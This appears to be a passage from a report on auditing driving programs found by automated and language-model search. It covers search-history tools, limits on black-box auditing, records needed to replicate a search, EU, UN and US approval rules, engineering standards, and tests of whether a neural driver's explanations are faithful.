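A long search produces more history than anyone can read. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring it. It draws the programs as a tree, with lines from parents to children and colours showing scores, and marks large improvements. Users can open a program to see its code, its test results and the language model's reasoning, or compare it with another. They can also steer the search by suggesting a change, merging two programs or preventing one from having further descendants.

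One of the researchers used it for about 16 hours over a week to evolve a program that routes data through a computing cluster. The researcher noticed that the best program used at most 20 of its permitted 50 seconds and told the model to make it keep searching until just before the limit, which raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging in an idea from another branch raised it to 45,000. Anyone reviewing the program can trace its long running time to one instruction from the researcher, but none of the driving programs described so far comes with a comparable history.

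Twelve engineers and graduate students then compared EvoMaestro with the web interface of an existing system, using each for 25 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own understanding of the search at 6.20 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the other interface, and they reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. Liang and colleagues do not report how often the participants' explanations were correct, and they warn that the tool's generated summaries may be plausible but wrong. The tool has handled only about 200 programs at once, fewer than the 730 iterations in the steel study.

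### Judging the program without its history

On one view, an auditor can examine only the finished program and ignore how the search produced it, just as engineers trust machine code without asking why the compiler arranged the instructions as it did. The automatic audit of the steel programs works this way. Formal proof is the best argument for this view, because a proof that the car decelerates at every gap below the safe distance holds whether the program came from a careful search or a lucky random seed. Hand-written programs have incomplete histories too, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the hand-tuned 1.5 any better than the searched 1.87.

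The comparison with compilers is limited because a driving program found by search has no equivalent of source code, which defines what a compiler's output must do and lets an engineer check it. The search has only demonstrations and an objective to work from. In scenes that neither covers, such as the one with the stationary lorry, nothing defines the right behaviour, and the auditor has to find those scenes some other way.

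Testing from the outside may not find them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* that telling equally good drivers apart can take almost as many questions as there are candidates. In driving terms, picture 1,000 programs that earn the same reward, each of which behaves oddly in a different one of 1,000 kinds of scene. An auditor who may ask what the program does in n scenes can identify it with a probability of at most

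$$\frac{n+1}{1000}$$

which is about 10 per cent after 100 questions. Reaching 90 per cent takes at least 899. The result is conditional, and Shihab and colleagues also give cases in which each answer reveals so much that a few questions are enough.

The theorem assumes that the auditor cannot see inside the program. An auditor with the code could look for the odd branch, so the theorem is a more direct argument for access to the code than for access to the search history. The history helps the auditor recognise that a branch is odd. For example, a rejected program that scored the same but slowed for the lorry would immediately draw attention to that scene.

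How much of the search history an assessor needs therefore depends on the evidence the developer offers. If the developer proves a property of the code that runs in the car, the assessor needs no history to trust the proof. A collision rate measured on the scenes that guided the search means little unless the assessor also knows how many candidate programs were tried. Testing on new scenes largely removes that problem, but only if the developer uses them once. If the developer keeps searching until some program passes, the new scenes have guided the search too.

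### Records for repeating a search

A third party who wanted to repeat a search would need at least these records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Definition of every input and operation | Listing the programs that the search could have returned |
| All demonstrations, including discarded ones | Checking which constants the data determine |
| The objective, or copies of the discriminator from throughout training | Recomputing why one candidate beat another |
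| Seeds, starting values, step limits and stopping rule | Running the same search again |
| Versions of the simulator and other software | Getting the same scores |
| Every candidate, with its tests and scores | Allowing for luck and comparing near-equal programs |
| Prompts, model version, settings, replies and human interventions | Replaying a search by a language model |

The search in the last row can only be replayed, because a provider can change or withdraw the model, and the model's replies to the same prompt vary. A third party can rerun the saved programs to confirm the scores and the selection, but cannot make the model generate the same programs again.

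Siboni and colleagues released more than most: the simulator set-up, the search logs, two pools of programs with their scores, and an exact list of software versions, since the rewards depend on the simulator's version. Even so, for 22 of the 52 runs, their logs omit the model's temperature, which controls how varied its replies are. They also found that 35 runs, mostly ones doing poorly, had ended before their planned length, which could have distorted the comparison of run lengths. The main conclusions still held, which they could check only because they had kept the unsuccessful runs.

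Rerunning a search with the same seed confirms that the developer reported it honestly. To find out whether the result was typical, the third party has to repeat the search with a different seed, preferably many times. In the steel study, a single repeat would probably have produced a program scoring far below the published 55.5, even if neither side had made a mistake.

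## What safety assessors of vehicles ask for

A developer who kept all those records would still have to satisfy an approval authority, which has different requirements. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets those requirements. It covers vehicles that operate without a human driver within a set area, along a set route or while parking. A national authority must approve each type of vehicle and be satisfied that it adds no risk compared with human-driven vehicles doing similar work.

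### Documents and tests in the European Union

The developer has to list every variable that the driving system senses or receives, give its working range and describe how it affects the car's behaviour. The developer must also outline how the system makes decisions, name the design methods and tools, and provide evidence of how the system's logic was determined, but source code is not required. The developer keeps the detailed hazard analysis as confidential material, which the authority can inspect, for instance at the company's offices. Assessors then spot-check whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the car works as the argument describes.

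A developer with a searched program could answer some of these points unusually well, because the program shows how each of its inputs affects the decision. But the regulation covers the whole driving system, whose inputs are camera, lidar and radar signals, so the developer would also have to explain how the system converts those signals into a gap in metres. Explaining why the program has the logic it does could also be difficult. Gradient descent chose the logic of Sun and colleagues' program to satisfy a discriminator, and the regulation does not settle whether that explanation would be enough.

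The authority must also run or witness physical tests. In one of them, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters its lane, is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here v_rel is the closing speed, β is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s² if everyone on board wears a seat belt), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it may take to reach full braking. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

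Suppose a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s cuts in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The limit is 5/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.67 seconds, or a gap of 3.3 metres. On the earlier assumptions, the searched thresholds put the car in its deceleration phase at any gap below 62.6 metres, so the program's decision is right and a solver could prove it. To pass the test, the car must also detect the other vehicle and brake hard almost immediately, which depends on the sensors, the controller and the brakes.

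Tests like this can expose a fault even when no one knows where it is. The regulation's examples of events include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's software in Tempe assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and testing that event might well have revealed this. The same test could have missed the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, because the software might have given a standard dummy on a clear track the same label throughout.

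Simulation can supplement the physical tests but cannot replace them. The developer must show that the simulator's results match physical ones, verify the simulator's code, and vary its parameters to find out which matter most. These requirements are more specific than any in the regulation for the code that drives the car. Cars cannot stop in the motorway simulator used for ADRD, so it would provide no useful evidence about emergency braking.

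The authority also audits the developer's safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding risks, testing changes and correcting faults. The certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years. After releasing the driving system, the developer must report serious collisions without delay and report on the driving system's performance every year.

The car must record events such as emergency braking and collisions, with the time, the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The list of required driving-system data does not include the gap that a decision program received or the phase it selected. An investigator might therefore know which program was running but be unable to work out what it did. A developer could record these values with little storage, since a program found by search has so few inputs.

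In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly to prepare for cars that park themselves. Manufacturers could previously register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year under the EU scheme, and the European Commission is lifting that limit for self-parking cars first. The amendment does not change what developers must disclose about the vehicles' decisions.

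Self-parking may be the most realistic use for programs found by search. The speed limit is 30 km/h, the area is restricted, and two state machines found by search drove perfectly when the task was to leave a parking space. But the car must also avoid every collision with people or objects in its path, no matter how they got there, and those state machines received their gap measurements from a simulator.

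### The UN regulation and the United States

A United Nations regulation on automated driving is close to entering into force. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved it in June 2026, along with a parallel text for countries outside the main agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the two texts as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

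On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its 1958 agreement on vehicle standards of the draft, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation is still a draft in early December 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. This seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those supported the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

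Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the rules before the vote, explains how approval will work. The developer must show in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The safety case sets out safety claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The authority reviews it and checks that the developer's scenarios cover what the car could reasonably encounter. The developer also needs a safety management system and must report significant safety events after release.

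Another law firm's summary, Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that no single validation method is sufficient, so a developer could not rely on simulation alone, or presumably on mathematical proof alone. Neither summary mentions a duty to hand over source code. The safety case might include a decision program if the developer chose to use it as evidence.

The United States belongs to a 1998 agreement rather than the 1958 one, and under it the parallel UN text is only a template that each country may adopt or ignore. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, although the Department of Transportation had asked for public comments on the template in January. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and the federal regulator can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards.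 Some states also require permits.

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Draft UN Regulation 185 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Objection period running | No rule specific to automated driving |
| Source code | Not on the list of documents | Not mentioned in the summaries | Not required before sale |
| Decision logic | Outline, and evidence of how the developer determined it | As part of the safety case, if relevant | Not required before sale |
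| Tests | Track and road, with simulation in support | Simulation, track and road | None specific to automated driving |
| Safety management | Audit and certificate | Required | Not required |
| After release | Reports to authorities | Reports to authorities | Investigations and recalls |

A developer who wanted credit for a readable program would therefore have to volunteer it. An authority in Europe could take the program into account, but it could also approve a neural driver that nobody can read if the developer's documents, tests and procedures were good enough.

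### Judging the car by its behaviour

Eriksson (2026) criticises this approach in *A Laboratory on the Road*. He argues that existing vehicle approval methods cannot cope with automated driving, because nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how such a car will behave on the road. In his analysis, the 2022 regulation responds by restricting where the car may drive, testing the whole system's behaviour instead of its components' mechanisms, and continuing to collect evidence after the car is on sale. In his view, approval therefore never resolves the uncertainty. The authorities and the developer keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, and the public become the subjects of an experiment.

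The regulation's text supports much of this. It makes the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even after the authority has judged the remaining risk acceptable. A developer that departs from the regulation's standard assumptions about a scenario must support its own with data from cars in service.

But the regulation does cover mechanisms to some extent. Besides the outline of decision-making, it requires assessors to check how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, for example by feeding in a false signal. This check is easier if the units exchange named quantities. An assessor could tell a program found by search that a gap is 63 metres when it is really 60 and see what the car does, whereas a network that maps pixels directly to steering may have no separate value for the gap that the assessor could change.

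Eriksson builds on three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell described in 2016. Outsiders may fail to understand an algorithm because its owner keeps it secret, because they lack the technical skill, or because a learned algorithm works on a scale and in a way that does not match human reasoning. Eriksson adds a fourth form, which arises when a car's behaviour emerges from its interaction with an open environment. Writing the decision module as a short program would largely remove its mismatch with human reasoning and lower the skill needed to understand it. It would not reduce secrecy, and it would do little to make the car's interactions with other drivers easier to understand.

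Some of the uncertainty would remain under any approval process. The regulation gives developers an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone, a developer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars nearly three and a half years of driving day and night. By comparison, Sun and colleagues' 50 roundabout merges took about 37 seconds each, or about half an hour in total.

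No developer could collect that much evidence for every new software version before release, so some monitoring on public roads is unavoidable. Eriksson's objection is more persuasive as a criticism of what the approval process omits. An authority that examined mechanisms more closely could find some faults before sale that would otherwise take years of driving to appear, such as a car that accelerates from a standstill behind another vehicle.

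### What the engineering standards add

The law leaves much of the method to engineering standards. The European regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faulty electronics and software, and in ISO/PAS 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses a lorry. Developers of automated vehicles can also use UL 4600, an American safety-case standard first published in 2020, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. A developer would have to work out how these documents apply to a program search.

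The most difficult part of ISO 26262 for such a developer is probably its treatment of software tools. The developer has to consider whether an error in a tool could introduce a fault into the car or cause the tool to miss one, and how likely someone is to notice the error. If it would probably go unnoticed, the developer needs strong evidence that the tool is reliable. Engineers can test a compiler on programs whose correct behaviour they know, but they cannot test a program search this way because nobody knows in advance which program it should return.

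One way around this is to check every program the search returns as thoroughly as hand-written code, without trusting the search. Developers then need little evidence that the search is reliable, but they need a lot for the verification tool, which can also make mistakes. The audit software in the steel-rolling study at first produced invalid proofs for 63 programs. ISO 26262 also calls for developers to trace software back to written requirements, and a search that starts from recordings has none. Someone would have to write them separately, although a developer who planned to use a solver would need a list of properties anyway.

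ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence about machine-learned parts, including whether the training data suit the task and how the developer will detect problems after release. It applies to the perception networks. An assessor would have good reason to ask the same questions about the recorded drives used to produce a searched program, although a developer might argue that the specification does not cover the finished program because it is ordinary code. The coefficient of 1.87 came from those drives, much as a network's weights come from training data.

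UL 4600 does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. It asks the developer to build a safety case and have an independent assessor examine it. The developer might start from the claim that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A readable program would support some of the claims that an assessor is likely to need:

| Claim | Does a readable program support it? | Other evidence needed |
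|---|---|---|
| The program selects deceleration at every gap below the safe distance | Yes, with a proof | A check that the car runs the same code |
| The decision depends only on the listed quantities | Yes | Definitions of every operation |
| An update changes only the decisions the developer intended | Yes, within the decision module | Tests of everything else in the update |
| The measured gap and speed are accurate enough | No | Perception tests in the approved conditions |
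| The car brakes hard enough once it decides to | No | Track tests on dry and wet roads |
| The demonstrations suit the approved roads and weather | No | Records of the drives |
| The car is at least as safe as a careful human driver | No | Driving tests and monitoring after release |

The claim about updates may be the most valuable of these in practice, because developers change their software often. Suppose a developer raises the coefficient from 1.87 to 2.0. For a car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, the only change is that the car now decelerates at gaps between 62.6 and 67.0 metres, where it used to follow. An assessor can work out this range from the code and concentrate new tests on it, which would not be possible with a retrained neural driver.

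The UN regulation requires developers to establish the last claim in the table. A program can help establish it by ruling out certain faults, but a developer who presented only the program and its proofs would be far from approval.

### Explaining a neural driver instead

Some researchers keep the neural driver and generate explanations of its decisions. Daws (2026), in *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions*, reports on a system from the robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that explains a car's decisions as it drives. This could help a passenger or a safety driver. An auditor would need the explanations to be faithful, meaning that they give the factors that actually produced the decision, and a quick explanation can still be unfaithful.

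In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to make explanations faithful by choosing different training data. Driving models that produce written reasoning usually learn it from explanations that people or other models wrote afterwards. Gao and colleagues instead recorded what three rule-based planners did as they chose a path in simulation. One follows the car ahead, another can also change lanes, and the third, a version of PDM, proposes several paths, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest.

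Software turned each record into text with four parts. In an invented example, these might be:

```
scene:       approaching a junction in the right-hand lane
constraint:  vehicle ahead is too close for the current speed
candidates:  keep speed (rejected), slow down (accepted)
decision:    slow down and stay in the lane
```

The researchers then trained a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, to take in camera images and produce first the text and then the path. The data came from 520 nuPlan scenarios, some of which they kept aside for testing. They compared models trained with detailed reasoning, with a concise version and with none, and measured how far each model's path was from the planner's over three seconds. A miss is a path whose error exceeds a set threshold:

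| Training | Average error, 3 cameras | Misses, 3 cameras | Average error, 8 cameras | Misses, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.47 | 8.30% | 0.54 | 10.13% |
| Concise reasoning | 0.28 | 6.90% | 0.27 | 6.50% |
| Detailed reasoning | 0.26 | 6.40% | 0.26 | 5.99% |

Training on the planners' reasoning clearly helped the model imitate them, and the concise version provided most of the gain. These results do not measure faithfulness, because they compare only the paths. They also do not show how safely the model drives, since a model that exactly copied a planner's mistake would have an error of zero.

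Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction". This is true of the planners, whose recorded steps determined their paths, but not necessarily of the model trained to produce similar text and paths. Because the model writes the text first, the text can influence the path. But the model could also work out the path from the camera images and produce the text separately. The lower errors are consistent with either possibility, since learning to write the reasoning might improve how the model interprets images even if the text does not affect the path.

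The paper also lists "more behaviorally consistent rationales" among its contributions. Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, because a model that always wrote "slow down" when it slowed down would be consistent even if the words had no effect on its driving. A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the text before the model produces its path. If the path stays the same when "slow down" is replaced with "keep speed", the written decision was not the reason for the path. Researchers would need to repeat this test over many scenes and for each of the four parts, since the path might depend on the decision but not on the stated constraint.

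A program found by search has an advantage here because the auditor reads the same program that makes the decision. Even if perception supplies a gap that does not exist, the code correctly shows how the program used it. A developer who wants this property and already has a good rule-based planner could also run that planner in the car instead of training a network to imitate its driving and reasoning.

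### Who is allowed to look

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system that needs a human to watch the road, so the regulation for driverless vehicles does not apply. The approval still shows how much an outsider can learn about an authority's reasons.

RDW has refused to explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system was safe. It told Reuters that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*). Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much.

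Outsiders have a particular reason to want the details, because Reuters had reported in June that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated US safety figures. RDW responded that it had not relied on those figures and had done "extensive testing" of its own on tracks and public roads. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because RDW did not specify how it measured safety.

The Dutch decision also matters beyond the Netherlands, because RDW has promoted the system's adoption across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in European cities based on one national approval. According to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026), Finland had also approved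 the system by 11 November, and the EU had not yet voted.

The main obstacle in this dispute is that RDW is withholding the test conditions, pass marks and results, not that Tesla's neural network is opaque. Any vehicle engineer could read these documents, and replacing the network with a readable program would not have made them public.

A searched program could even give its developer a stronger reason for secrecy, because a competitor could easily copy a program short enough for an auditor to read in a few minutes. Under the 2022 regulation, a developer could show the program to assessors at its own offices and give nobody else a copy. The authority would then see far more of how the decision module works than it can with a neural driver, but independent researchers, journalists and crash victims would still have to rely on what the authority told them.

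An authority could narrow that gap without publishing the program by releasing the test conditions and results, the properties the developer proved, and the assumptions behind each proof. An outside engineer could then object, without seeing the code, that a proof assumes braking of 4 m/s², which a car may not manage on a wet road. The engineer would still have to trust the authority's claim that the proof is valid and applies to the program in the cars on sale.
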